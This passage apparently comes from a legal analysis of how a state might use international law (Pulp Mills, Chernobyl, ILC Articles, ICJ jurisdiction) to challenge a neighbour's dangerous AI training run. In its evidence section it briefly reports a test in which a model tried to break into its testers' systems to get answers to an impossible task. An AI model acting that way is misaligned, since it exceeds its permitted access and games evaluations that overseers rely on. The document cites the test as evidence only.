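The Chamber cited as authority the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France. Two French agents had taken part in sinking a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour. France agreed to keep them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but let them leave early. Crawford, in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, uses the case to illustrate a continuing breach, which lasts as long as the state fails to comply. Another of his examples is a state that keeps in force a law that conflicts with a treaty. A could argue that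 B's failure to supervise dangerous training is also a continuing breach, which B must end now.

A should plead the duties to authorise, monitor and plan for emergencies as separate duties of conduct. B breaches each one if it fails to perform it at the proper time, whatever happens later. The International Law Commission's final commentary and the climate opinion support A on this point. A can plead the general duty to prevent harm as a second argument, in case the court agrees with Brunnée.

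The two readings give different results only when a government is careless and lucky:

| B's conduct | The run ends safely | A catastrophe follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B took proper care | No breach on either reading | No breach on either reading |
| B was careless | Breach only if the duty concerns conduct | Breach on either reading |

### When the breach would begin

The genocide judgment is more useful to A on when a state must act. A state's duty arises as soon as it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, even if it is not certain. The state cannot excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed anyway.

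The Court judged Serbia partly by its influence over the killers, who were outside its territory. B has much more control over a company subject to B's laws. To show what Serbia knew, the judges cited a meeting on 14 July 1995 at which a European negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Milošević that he was seriously concerned about Srebrenica. A formal letter from A, with the company's document attached, would similarly show what B knew.

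B may already be in breach if its officials knew of the estimate and ignored it, or if a reasonable regulator would have asked for it. If they could not have known, the letter gives them notice. They would then need time to question the company and consult experts, but with four months left, that should take weeks. The clearest breach would occur on the day the run starts if B has still not decided whether to allow it, because authorisation must come before the run. A further breach could follow if tests during the run revealed new dangers and B did nothing.

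B can avoid all of this without banning the project. Suppose it examines the run, requires safeguards that credibly reduce the risk to the lowest practicable level, places inspectors in the data centre and prepares to cut the power. A may still consider the remaining risk intolerable. But the test in the genocide judgment was whether Serbia had "manifestly failed" to take the measures within its power, and a court that applied it to B would probably find no breach of the duty of care, even if a disaster followed.

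### Chernobyl

States with a good legal argument may still not bring a claim. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments destroyed or restricted food, and some British restrictions on sheep farming lasted until 2012. The affected states had evidence of a serious accident, late notice and physical harm, but none brought a claim against the Soviet Union.

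Lawyers have suggested several reasons why no state claimed compensation from the Soviet Union after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The Soviet Union had not joined the nuclear liability treaties or accepted the jurisdiction of an international court that could hear a claim. It was unclear whether customary law made it liable for the damage itself or only for a lack of care, which outsiders would have struggled to prove. Many of the affected countries also had their own reactors and may not have wanted to create a precedent. A has no large AI laboratory, so it has less to fear from a precedent, but it faces the other obstacles and has not yet suffered any damage. The Swiss response to the Sandoz fire later that year shows that a state may accept responsibility without a court, but A cannot count on the host state, B, to do the same.

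Governments responded to Chernobyl mainly by making new rules. Pemmaraju notes that they concluded two conventions in 1986, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The first requires states to report details such as the time and place of the accident, its likely cause, the radioactive release and the measures planned to protect people. An AI version could require them to report which model was involved, what it had done, whether copies had left the data centre and how other states could protect their networks. The 1992 Rio Declaration called for notice before a potentially harmful activity as well as after an accident.

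A could propose a short agreement of this kind to B while saving its legal claim for later. B might accept this more readily than an accusation, since it could promise to report accidents without admitting fault. Governments adopted the notification convention five months after Chernobyl, which was remarkably fast for a treaty. Even at that pace, if A and B started today, they would finish a month after the company's training run began.

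## Impact assessment, notice and consultation before training begins

Before State B can sensibly decide whether to allow the training run, it has to find out how the run might affect State A, tell A, and listen to A's response. Lawyers call these steps procedural duties, to distinguish them from the substantive duty to prevent harm. Breaches of these duties are probably the easiest part of A's claim to prove, because it is easier to show that B skipped a study or failed to notify A than that B's safeguards were weak. But the leading case suggests that a state can prove a procedural breach and still receive very little in the way of a remedy.

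### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

Argentina and Uruguay share the River Uruguay and manage it through a joint commission under a 1975 treaty. A country that plans works affecting the river must inform the commission, which has 30 days to judge whether the plan might cause the other country significant damage. If the commission finds that it might, or can't decide, the planning country must notify the other, which has 180 days to respond. If that country objects, the two have another 180 days to negotiate, after which either may go to the International Court of Justice.

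Uruguay approved two pulp mills near the town of Fray Bentos, on its side of the river. The Spanish company ENCE planned one, and the Finnish company Botnia planned the other. LatinFinance (2006) put the cost at $1.7 billion and called the project the largest single foreign investment in Uruguay's history.

The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) describes how Uruguay handled the treaty procedure. The commission asked for the Spanish company's impact assessment in October 2002 and again in April 2003, but received only a summary written for the public. Uruguay authorised that mill on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the assessment 18 days later. It authorised the Finnish mill in February 2005 without sending the commission any documents about it. In August 2005, the two governments began talks in a technical group, and Uruguay let the Finnish company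 start building a chimney and concrete foundations. The group met twelve times, and by early February 2006 both governments had declared the talks a failure.

Argentina sued on 4 May 2006 and asked the International Court of Justice to halt construction until it gave judgment. The Court refused on 13 July, by 14 votes to 1. It found nothing to show that the decision to authorise the mills posed "an imminent threat of irreparable damage", as quoted in Opinio Juris' *ICJ Rejects Argentina’s Request for Provisional Measures* (2006). According to InforMEA, the Court was also not convinced that it would be unable to remedy a breach later. Rosalyn Higgins, the presiding judge, warned that Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks" of a later ruling against it.

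The Spanish company gave up its site that September. The Finnish mill began operating on 9 November 2007, more than two years before the Court gave judgment in April 2010. By thirteen votes to one, the judges held that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. By eleven votes to three, they held that it had not breached its duties to protect the river, because the evidence did not show that the mill had harmed it. Argentina wanted the Court to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill and pay compensation. The Court unanimously refused and treated its declaration of the breach as sufficient satisfaction. The mill kept running, so the risk that Higgins had described did not materialise.

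### What the judgment gives State A

The Court did interpret the procedural duties strictly, and several of its findings would help A. Uruguay argued that the companies had themselves told the commission about the mills. The Court held that information from companies or other non-governmental sources cannot replace notice from the state. B therefore could not rely on a document on the developer's website as notice to A.

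The Court also held that notice must come before the state decides whether a project is environmentally acceptable, and that Uruguay could not authorise or begin the work while the procedure was running. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be no point in negotiating. Uruguay called the foundations preparatory work, but the Court treated them as part of building the mill. By the same reasoning, B could not let the company train the first tenth of the model during talks by calling it a test.

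Once the negotiating period ended, however, Uruguay could build "at its own risk". The Court rejected Argentina's argument that construction had to wait for the final judgment.

All of these findings rest on the 1975 treaty, and A and B have no such treaty. A could still cite two passages to argue that the ban on starting during talks applies more generally. Uruguay acknowledged that international law requires a state to hold off on all but preparatory work while it negotiates. The Court described the treaty as "perfectly in keeping" with international law, because good faith governs co-operation between states. B would reply that one litigant's concession and a general remark about good faith do not make a customary rule. That reply is fair, but if B had already started training, it would still find it hard to explain how it was negotiating in good faith about whether to start.

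### The duty to assess

The judgment's most important contribution to general law concerns impact assessments. Argentina and Uruguay agreed that Uruguay had to make one, but the Court went further. It found that states had accepted the practice so widely that general international law may now require an assessment when a planned industrial activity could have a significant harmful effect across a border, "in particular, on a shared resource". A state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence.

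B would point out that a training run is not obviously "industrial" and does not involve a shared resource such as a river. In 2015, however, the Court held that the underlying principle applies to proposed activities in general, and the words "in particular" suggest that a shared resource is only the clearest example. B's remaining objection is that both judgments concern the environment, which is part of the same dispute about the scope of the duty of prevention.

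The Court left each state to decide what the assessment must cover, either in legislation or when it considers a particular project. In deciding, the state must take account of the project's nature and size, its likely harm and the need for due diligence. It must carry out the assessment before the project goes ahead and monitor the effects afterwards.

This gives B a lot of freedom. Uruguay argued that an assessment need not cover "remote or purely speculative risks", and B would repeat the argument. But an assessment that ignored the developer's own estimate of a catastrophe could hardly satisfy due diligence. The Court was easily satisfied that Uruguay had considered alternative sites. It was enough that the Finnish company had compared four before choosing Fray Bentos.

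### The order of the steps

The International Court of Justice's *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015) put the duties in order:

1. The state checks whether the planned activity carries a risk of significant harm across the border.
2. If it does, the state makes a full impact assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state notifies the other state and consults it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk.

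Costa Rica had built its riverside road without an assessment and could not show that it had made even the preliminary check. The Court inferred the risk from the closeness of the road, which followed the river for about 108 kilometres. Costa Rica's studies after construction began did not count, because an assessment is meant to inform a decision that the state has not yet made.

The same sequence can also work against a threatened state. Because Costa Rica had made no assessment, the Court did not decide whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua. A's safer main claim is therefore that B neither checked the run for risk nor assessed it, with the lack of notice as a further breach.

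In the joined case, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua's dredging of the same river breached no procedural or substantive environmental duty. Nicaragua did not have to make an impact assessment because the dredging did not carry a risk of significant harm across the border. B will try to win on the same point by declaring the run safe. That declaration would not settle the matter, because the judges in Nicaragua's case examined the evidence on the dredging themselves.

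The Court returned to notice in 2022, in a case between Chile and Bolivia over the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile. Chile complained that Bolivia had not told it about small works near the river. It relied on a UN convention on shared rivers that neither country had joined. Chile argued that parts of the convention reflected customary law and required notice even when the risk was lower than one of significant harm. The Court held that under customary law a state must notify and consult its neighbour about a planned activity that poses a risk of significant harm. Chile's claim failed because it had not shown any such risk.

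The Silala judgment helps A because it confirms that customary international law requires notice and consultation, at least for shared rivers. It also means that B does not have to report every AI project to its neighbours, so A must show that this training run is dangerous enough to require notice. A can use the company's document as evidence.

### The procedure in the 2001 Articles

The 2001 Articles turn these general duties into a more detailed procedure, with a time limit and a way for a state that has not been notified to take part.

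Article 7 requires B to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other states. The International Law Commission expected the company to carry out most of the assessment under government guidelines. But it presumed that the government would appoint an authority to evaluate the result and would accept responsibility for the conclusions, so B could not blame the company for a bad assessment that B's officials had approved.

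Under Article 8, if the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, B must notify A and send it the assessment and the available technical information behind it. This information includes the analysis as well as the raw data, so A should receive the reasoning behind the 1% figure. B does not have to do new research for A. B must then wait up to six months for A's response before deciding whether to authorise the run.

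**Consultation (Articles 9 and 10).** Either state can ask for consultations, which the two states must begin by agreeing on a reasonable time frame. They aim for a solution both can accept, based on a fair balance of their interests. If they fail to agree, B may go ahead but must still take A's interests into account. The Commission did not want the consultations to become a formality.

Article 10 lists factors for the two states to weigh, without ranking them. They include the degree of risk and the means of reducing or repairing the harm, the importance of the activity to B, the cost of prevention, the possibility of doing the work elsewhere or by other means, and the standards A applies at home. A's strongest argument is that nobody can repair a catastrophe that kills everyone. B will stress the medical and economic benefits of a more capable model, and A can answer that a pause of a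 few months would only delay most of them.

Another factor on the list is whether A would contribute to the cost of prevention. If an extra month of testing costs $50 million, as in the earlier example, A could offer to pay half, or $2.50 per inhabitant. It should offer this only for protection beyond what B already owes, because the Commission started from the principle that the operator or the host state pays for prevention.

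**A request from a state that received no notice (Article 11).** This provision fits A's situation best. A state with reasonable grounds to fear significant harm may ask the host state to apply Article 8, and must attach a documented explanation. The Commission wanted "more than a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". If B concludes that it owes no notice, it must give A documented reasons within a reasonable time. If these do not satisfy A, the two must promptly consult at A's request.

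During those consultations, A may ask B to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. The Commission's commentary refers to suspending the implementation of plans, so A could request a suspension before the run starts. The procedure's weak point is B's deadline for replying, "a reasonable time", which has no fixed limit. If B took four months to explain why it had no obligation to A, the run would start before the consultations.

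**Information during and after the activity (Articles 12 and 13).** The two states must exchange relevant information while the activity continues, and afterwards if it leaves something dangerous behind. The Commission's example was nuclear waste. A finished model is a good parallel because the file remains dangerous after training ends. The states must also inform the people at risk and find out their views, and A must do this for its own public before it replies to B.

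Article 14 allows B to withhold information that is vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property.

### Which steps are custom

A cannot rely on all of this equally, because the Articles mix rules that the Court has confirmed with proposals that no court has adopted.

| Step | Article | Legal position at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
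| Check for a significant risk | Implied by 7 | Custom, at least for environmental harm |
| Make an assessment | 7 | Custom, with the same limit |
| Notify and consult | 8 and 9 | Custom once there is a risk of significant harm |
| Wait up to six months for a reply | 8 | Proposal |
| Weigh the listed factors | 10 | Proposal, useful as a guide |
| Answer a state that received no notice | 11 | Proposal, with parallels in treaties |
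| Suspend the activity during talks | 11 | Proposal, with some support from good faith |
| Monitor and exchange information | 12 | Monitoring is custom; regular exchange is less certain |
| Inform and hear the public | 13 | Proposal |
| Withhold secrets | 14 | Proposal, though common in treaties |

In the pulp mills case, the Court held that Article 13 and the other texts Argentina cited created no legal obligation to consult the people affected. Uruguay cited Article 9, which it said reflected general international law, because that article allows a host state to proceed after consultations fail. If B makes the same argument, A can reply that B must also accept the rest of Article 9, including the duty to consult first.

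A should therefore lead its complaint with the customary duties and use the Articles to show what good faith requires in practice. Even if a court rejected the six-month period, B would still have to give A enough time to reply meaningfully.

### Seven months on a calendar

Suppose B sends A a complete assessment today for a run due to start in four months and end in seven. If A takes the full six months to reply, its reply will come two months after the planned start. To follow Article 8, B would have to postpone the start by at least two months. If B treated the six months as only a proposal and started on time, the company would have finished two-thirds of the run before A's reply was due.

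B probably has no assessment to send today. If it needed two months to prepare one, the six-month period would end a month after training did. The River Uruguay treaty's periods of 30, 180 and 180 days would take even longer, about thirteen months in total. Lawmakers designed these procedures for factories and dams that take years to build.

A might be tempted to use every day of the six months simply to hold up the run. This would be a mistake. The Commission made the waiting period depend on co-operation and good faith, and a state that stalls gives the other a reason to stop waiting. A would do better to propose a timetable that fits into the 17 weeks or so before the start:

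| Week | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A sends its request to B's government |
| 2 | B answers and passes on what the company has already written |
| 8 | B sends A the full assessment |
| 12 | A replies |
| 12 to 16 | The two governments consult |
| 17 | B decides whether the run may start |

A would reply within four weeks, although Article 8 allows 26. In return, it could ask B to promise that the run will not start until the consultations end, even if an earlier step is late. A six-week assessment would be rushed, but the company should already have most of the information needed. If it does not, it is about to start a run that it thinks could kill everyone, and it has not studied the danger properly. That would give A an even better reason to ask for a delay.

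### What A's request should contain

A should address the request to B's government, with a copy to the company if it likes. The request should:

1. identify the company, the data centre and the planned dates
2. attach the company's document and explain why A believes it is genuine
3. describe how the model could harm people in A through loss of control, misuse or theft, with supporting evidence such as the intrusions of 2026
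4. ask whether B has checked the run for risk, and ask for the assessment and the analysis behind the 1% estimate
5. set a date for B's answer and propose the timetable above
6. ask for consultations at once and for no training of the model, including preliminary stages, until they end
7. offer to protect any secrets that B shares
8. cite customary law as well as Article 11, and reserve A's other rights

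The central paragraph could read:

> State A has reasonable grounds to believe that the planned training run involves a risk of significant harm to its population. It requests that State B assess that risk, share the assessment, and consult State A before deciding whether the run may begin. It also asks State B to reply within 14 days and to let no part of the run begin while consultations continue.

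If A obtained the document from a leak or from its intelligence service, attaching it could expose the source. But Article 11 requires a documented explanation, so A may have to choose between protecting its source and making a convincing request. A could ask an independent expert to read the document and confirm the figure, but B could fairly object to answering evidence that it cannot see.

The reservation of rights is a precaution. Uruguay argued that Argentina had given up its rights under the treaty procedure by agreeing to talks in the technical group. The Court rejected this because Argentina had made no "clear and unequivocal waiver". A can therefore accept informal talks, as long as it signs nothing that reads like a waiver.

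### What an assessment of a training run would cover

General law does not fix the content of an assessment, but a 1991 European treaty, the Espoo Convention, does. The International Law Commission reproduced its nine items in the commentary to Article 7. B may not be a party, but the list adapts well to AI:

| Item in the Convention | What it would cover for the training run |
| --- | --- |
| The project and its purpose | The size of the run, the abilities the company wants, and the tools and network access the model will have |
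| Alternatives, including no project | A smaller model, a later start, an isolated network, or no run |
| What the project could affect | A's population, hospitals, power grid and water supply |
| Likely effects and their significance | The probability and death toll for each route to harm |
| Measures to reduce harm | Protection of the model file, tests during training, and a reliable way to shut down |
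| Methods and assumptions | How the company arrived at 1% |
| Gaps in knowledge | What nobody can know before the model exists |
| Monitoring | Points at which training stops until officials have seen the test results |
| A plain summary | An account that A's ministers and public can understand |

Breaking the 1% down by route would make the assessment much more useful. Suppose theft accounts for 0.4 percentage points of it, and better security would remove three-quarters of that. Better security would then cut the total risk from 1% to 0.7%, which means 30,000 fewer expected deaths in A. The two governments could discuss whether the measure is worth its cost instead of arguing whether AI is dangerous in general.

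A training run is harder to assess than a pulp mill. Engineers can estimate a mill's waste from its design and from similar mills, and can predict how the river will carry it away. Before training begins, developers can only test earlier models and extrapolate, and a larger model may have abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

B should therefore assess the run in stages. It could authorise the first three weeks based on tests of earlier models, then require the company to stop and test the unfinished model before continuing. A three-month run would have room for about four such stages. The Court's requirement of continuous monitoring and the rule on major changes in Article 6 both support this approach. Assessment in stages gives A repeated chances to complain, but the alternative is for B to make the whole decision when it knows least about the model.

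### Safety reports and outside evaluators

Leading developers already produce some of this material. When they release a major model, they usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, which describes tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. This report is valuable evidence about the next model, but it usually comes after training has ended and is written to assess whether the company may responsibly release the model. A needs to know whether the company should train the model in the first place, and what could happen in A if something went wrong.

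Outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories come closer to what A needs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the American developer Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

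Evaluators with this kind of access could supply several items in the table, including the methods behind an estimate, the gaps in knowledge and the results of tests during training. They could also tell A whether the company's document reflects what its staff believe. An assessment that the company wrote alone would be less convincing.

But the comparison with bank examiners overstates these evaluators' power. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can give the bank orders, whereas these evaluators depend on agreements with the developers and cannot stop a run. The arrangements as announced give foreign governments no right to the evaluators' findings. Even a short delay in publication could matter to A, which has only four months before the run starts. And the developer in B may have no embedded evaluators.

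Even an excellent outside report would not fulfil B's duties, since the Court did not accept information from non-governmental sources as a substitute for notice from the state. B could still save time by requiring the company to admit independent evaluators, having its own officials review their findings, and sending the result to A. This would be a respectable assessment under Article 7, and if the company agreed, B could arrange it without passing a law on AI.

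### The exception for secrets

Article 14's exceptions for industrial secrets and national security could undo much of this. The facts needed to judge a model's danger are often the ones its developer guards most closely, such as its training methods, its test results and the security around its model files. The International Law Commission accepted that domestic law normally decides what counts as an industrial secret. B could therefore classify almost everything as a trade secret, or declare the whole project vital to national security, and send A a notice with no useful information.

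B would often have honest reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how the model could help someone make a biological weapon might itself help someone make one, and a description of the data centre's defences would be useful to thieves. A's networks might also be less secure than B's.

But the Commission described the exception as narrow, and it applies only to the duties to provide information under Articles 8, 12 and 13, not to the duties to assess the run or to consult. B could keep the test results secret, but it would still have to explain what it had done about them. B must also provide as much information as possible under the circumstances. The Commission gives as examples a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm. By that standard, B could not withhold the company's estimate of a catastrophe, although it might be able to withhold the technical details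 behind it.

A can make secrecy harder to justify by asking only for what it needs to know, such as whether the model can break into hospital networks, and not how the company trained it to do so. The two governments could also agree on a few experts to read the secret material inside B and report only their conclusions to A. Embedded evaluators could do this if the company and B released them from confidentiality for that purpose. B might still refuse because it fears a leak or does not trust A's allies. A should then ask B to name an expert it would accept, because if B rejects every possible reader, it is no longer providing as much information as it can.

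## Proving the case, finding a court and the remedies on offer

If State B rejects or ignores State A's request, A may want a court to decide. A would have to prove facts known mostly to a foreign company, and find a court with jurisdiction over B. The obvious choice is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), whose judgments are the source of much of the law that A relies on.

### Who has to prove what

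The state that asserts a fact in court normally has to prove it. In the pulp mills case, Argentina argued that the treaty on the River Uruguay took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay should have to show that the mills were safe. The ICJ agreed with Uruguay that the treaty did not reverse the burden of proof, though it said precaution might help in interpreting the treaty. It still expected Uruguay to co-operate by providing evidence that it held.

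A therefore cannot describe a frightening technology and leave B to prove it is safe. But precaution can still change what A has to prove, because the climate opinion published by the United Nations treats precaution as part of due diligence. If a state fails to exercise due diligence whenever it disregards plausible indications of a risk, A only has to prove that such indications existed and that B disregarded them.

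How A pleads the risk could decide the case. Suppose the judges think there is a 30% chance that the company's 1% estimate is sound and a 70% chance that the true risk is practically zero. A would lose if it had pleaded that the risk is 1%, because the judges think that is probably false, but it could win if it had pleaded that there are plausible indications of a grave risk. The judges' own probabilities imply an average risk of 0.3%, or 30,000 expected deaths in A.

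The climate opinion does put the burden on the accused state in one situation, when that state stays outside the climate treaties and does not co-operate with their members in an equivalent way. It then has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply with customary law. A could argue that a host state which ignores common safety standards should carry the same burden. The analogy is weak, because it needs a widely accepted treaty against which to judge the state's conduct, and there is none for AI training.

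Lawyers also disagree about how sure the judges must be. The Trail Smelter tribunal required clear and convincing evidence. *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood*, written in the pulp mills case, favours the balance of probabilities for environmental disputes, because a higher standard would make such claims almost impossible to prove. It keeps the higher standard for charges of exceptional gravity, such as Britain's allegation that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia to lay mines. A would accuse B of carelessness, a much milder charge. If A also alleged an armed attack, it would give the judges reason to demand stronger proof.

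### Evidence that only State B can reach

A cannot search the company's offices for evidence, just as Britain could not search Albania for evidence about the mines in the Corfu Channel case. The ICJ held in that case that a state's exclusive control of its territory does not shift the burden of proof, but it allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Such evidence carries special weight when a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion.

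A might be able to assemble such a series. The company wrote down its estimate, B has no procedure for approving training runs, no official has published or sent an assessment, and B did not answer A's letter. Together these facts suggest that B never examined the run. B could defeat the inference by producing a secret assessment, but then A would have part of what it wanted.

B might instead refuse to produce anything on grounds of national security. The precedents are discouraging for A. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders from the Court, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. A could ask the Court to appoint its own experts, as it did in that case, and to let them read sensitive material on restricted terms.

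B's government may also know very little. Porcaro, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the breach at Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. A government that relies on what developers tell it would learn of such an event even later. A would then find it harder to prove what B knew, but easier to prove that B was not monitoring the company.

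### Evidence that the risk is real

In the climate proceedings, the judges could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for the science. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so few governments could dispute the findings in court.

No body has comparable authority on AI catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, has a panel of experts nominated by governments, but the governments do not approve its text. Its first edition recorded that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be severe. The second edition judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities. B would cite the finding that systems could not yet do this, and A would cite the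 finding that they were improving. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) also describes the likelihood of catastrophic AI harm and the ways it could happen as contested.

Surveys provide estimates of the risk, but researchers disagree about it. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Most of the researchers contacted did not reply, and the answers varied with the wording of the question. The survey also asked about the whole future of AI, so it is weak evidence about one training run. If a 5% risk came from 100 equally dangerous runs, each would carry a risk of about 0.05%, a twentieth of the company's figure. That would still mean 5,000 expected deaths in A.

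A could also cite public statements by the heads of the laboratories. Those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. Judges tend to trust statements that go against the speaker's own interests. B would reply that a developer that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and that none of these people speaks for B's government.

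Test results and incidents are more concrete. Besides the intrusions of 2026, Porcaro mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model tried to break into the institute's own systems to find the answers to an impossible task. This is good evidence that models can pursue a goal by means their testers did not intend, but it is not evidence that they can kill on a large scale.

A's case therefore depends mainly on the company's document, which is the only evidence about this particular run. A should try to find a witness who can explain how the company arrived at 1%. If the figure came from tests and a worked-out account of what could go wrong, A could win without a scientific consensus. If an employee guessed it in a meeting, A would probably lose, even with the surveys and public statements.

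### Whether State B has accepted the Court

A state that can prove its case still needs a court that can hear it. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. Some states consent in advance by declaring that they accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The United Nations counted 74 such states among its 193 members in 2025, and Iceland made its own declaration in February 2026.

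The most important host states do not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. According to the notes in the United Nations' *Declarations recognizing as compulsory the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, the United States ended its acceptance in October 1985, and the People's Republic of China refused in 1972 to recognise its predecessor's acceptance. Overheid.nl's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows the position of other possible hosts.

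| Possible host state | Accepts compulsory jurisdiction? | Terms that matter to State A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No, since 1985 | A needs another route |
| China | No | A needs another route |
| France | No, since 1974 | A needs another route |
| Israel | No, since 1985 | A needs another route |
| South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | No | A needs another route |
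| United Kingdom | Yes | Six months' written notice; no claims by present or former Commonwealth members |
| Canada | Yes | Six months' written notice; no claims by Commonwealth members; no purely domestic matters |
| India | Yes | No claims by present or former Commonwealth members; no domestic matters; no national security measures |
| Japan | Yes | Few exclusions that would affect A |

The four states that accept also refuse to be sued by a state that accepted less than twelve months before filing. If A has never made a declaration, it is too late to make one for this case.

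The notice rule is almost as bad for A. If B had Britain's or Canada's terms and A gave notice today, A could not file until two months into the training run. Both countries can also change their reservations with immediate effect, so B could exclude disputes about AI before the notice period ended.

Poland, Romania and Slovakia exclude disputes about environmental protection from their acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. If B had made a similar reservation, the court could dismiss A's case if A described the catastrophe as environmental harm to show that the duty of prevention binds B. A would then do better to plead the Corfu Channel rule and the protection of human life. B can also rely on any exclusion in A's own declaration, because acceptance is reciprocal.

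### Other ways to reach a decision

Many treaties contain a clause that sends disputes about them to the ICJ, and such a clause works even if a state has never accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. A bulletin from the Centre for International Law in Singapore, CIL (2025), reports that Lithuania sued Belarus in May 2025 under such a clause in a protocol on migrant smuggling to which both belong. It was the first contentious case before the Court for either country.

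A would struggle to find a suitable treaty clause. The Council of Europe's convention on AI leaves its parties to settle disputes through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a procedure for complaints between states that have both accepted it, but the procedure does not send those complaints to the ICJ. A treaty clause would also limit the case to breaches of that treaty.

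B could still agree to arbitrate this one dispute, as Canada did over the Trail smelter. If B's government wishes its neighbours well, it might prefer a private arbitration with a short timetable to a public quarrel. A should offer this early, because only a special agreement lets the two states set every deadline themselves.

**An advisory opinion** does not require B's consent. The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ a legal question if enough governments vote for it. A would need a general question, such as what states must do before they allow dangerous training, because the Court might decline to use an advisory opinion to settle a dispute between two named states. The opinion would not bind B, and it would probably come too late. The General Assembly requested the climate opinion on 29 March 2023 and received it almost 28 months later. The Court's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the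 occupied Palestinian territory took only seven months, but even at that speed A would receive the answer as the training run ended.

Article 19 of the 2001 Articles proposes **a fact-finding commission**. If the two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either may ask for an impartial commission. Each state names one member, and those two choose a chair from a third country. If B refuses to name anyone for three months, A may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint an outsider as the commission's sole member. Both states must consider its findings in good faith.

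This design suits a dispute that depends on technical facts, and under the Articles B could not block it simply by staying away. But if B used all the time available, setting up the commission would take nine months. B could also refuse the whole procedure, because the Articles are not a treaty. A's best course is to propose that the two governments set up the commission now, perhaps with the experts they would trust to read the company's secrets.

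### Who may sue when everyone is in danger

B might object that A has no special grievance, since the catastrophe would kill everyone. In 1966 the ICJ dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia, because it found that they had no legal right or interest of their own in the matter. But the no-harm principle protects each state from harm that comes from another's territory, and A does not lose that protection just because other states share the danger.

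A has a second answer in the climate opinion, where the Court held that states owe the duty to protect the climate system to the international community as a whole, so any state may complain of a breach. Jutta Brunnée, writing in Völkerrechtsblog, reads this as covering every duty to prevent environmental harm, including the duties to assess and to notify. B would point out that the Court was thinking of shared resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Still, it would be strange if every state could complain about damage to the atmosphere but not about a risk to all human life.

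The wider right to sue could help if A accepted the Court's jurisdiction too recently to bring a case. A friendly State D that accepted it decades ago, on terms that match B's, could sue instead. According to the climate opinion, a state that is not itself injured may demand an end to the breach and guarantees against repetition, but not compensation for itself. That limit would matter little to A or D, since they want to prevent the harm. However, the right to sue does not create jurisdiction. If B has never accepted the Court's jurisdiction, D is in the same position as A.

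More than one host state may be responsible, for instance if the company trains its model on rented computers in State C. The Court held that an injured state may pursue each wrongdoer separately. *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the Court did not work out how to divide liability among several states, a gap that matters mainly for compensation.

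### The nuclear tests in the Pacific

The closest precedent for an order to stop a hazardous activity comes from France's nuclear tests. In the early 1970s France exploded nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above French Polynesia, and radioactive fallout reached other countries. Australia and New Zealand sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 9 May 1973. Australia argued that the Court had jurisdiction under a 1928 treaty on settling disputes or, failing that, because France had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction (ICJ 1974). France refused to take part, replying a week later that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction.

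A court can make an interim order to protect a state's rights while it considers the case. Australia asked the ICJ to order France to "desist from any further atmospheric nuclear tests" until judgment (ICJ, 1973). On 22 June 1973, only 44 days after Australia filed, the court told France to avoid tests that would deposit fallout on Australian territory. This was formally narrower than the ban Australia wanted. New Zealand obtained a similar order the same day, by eight votes to six (ICJ, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, 1973).

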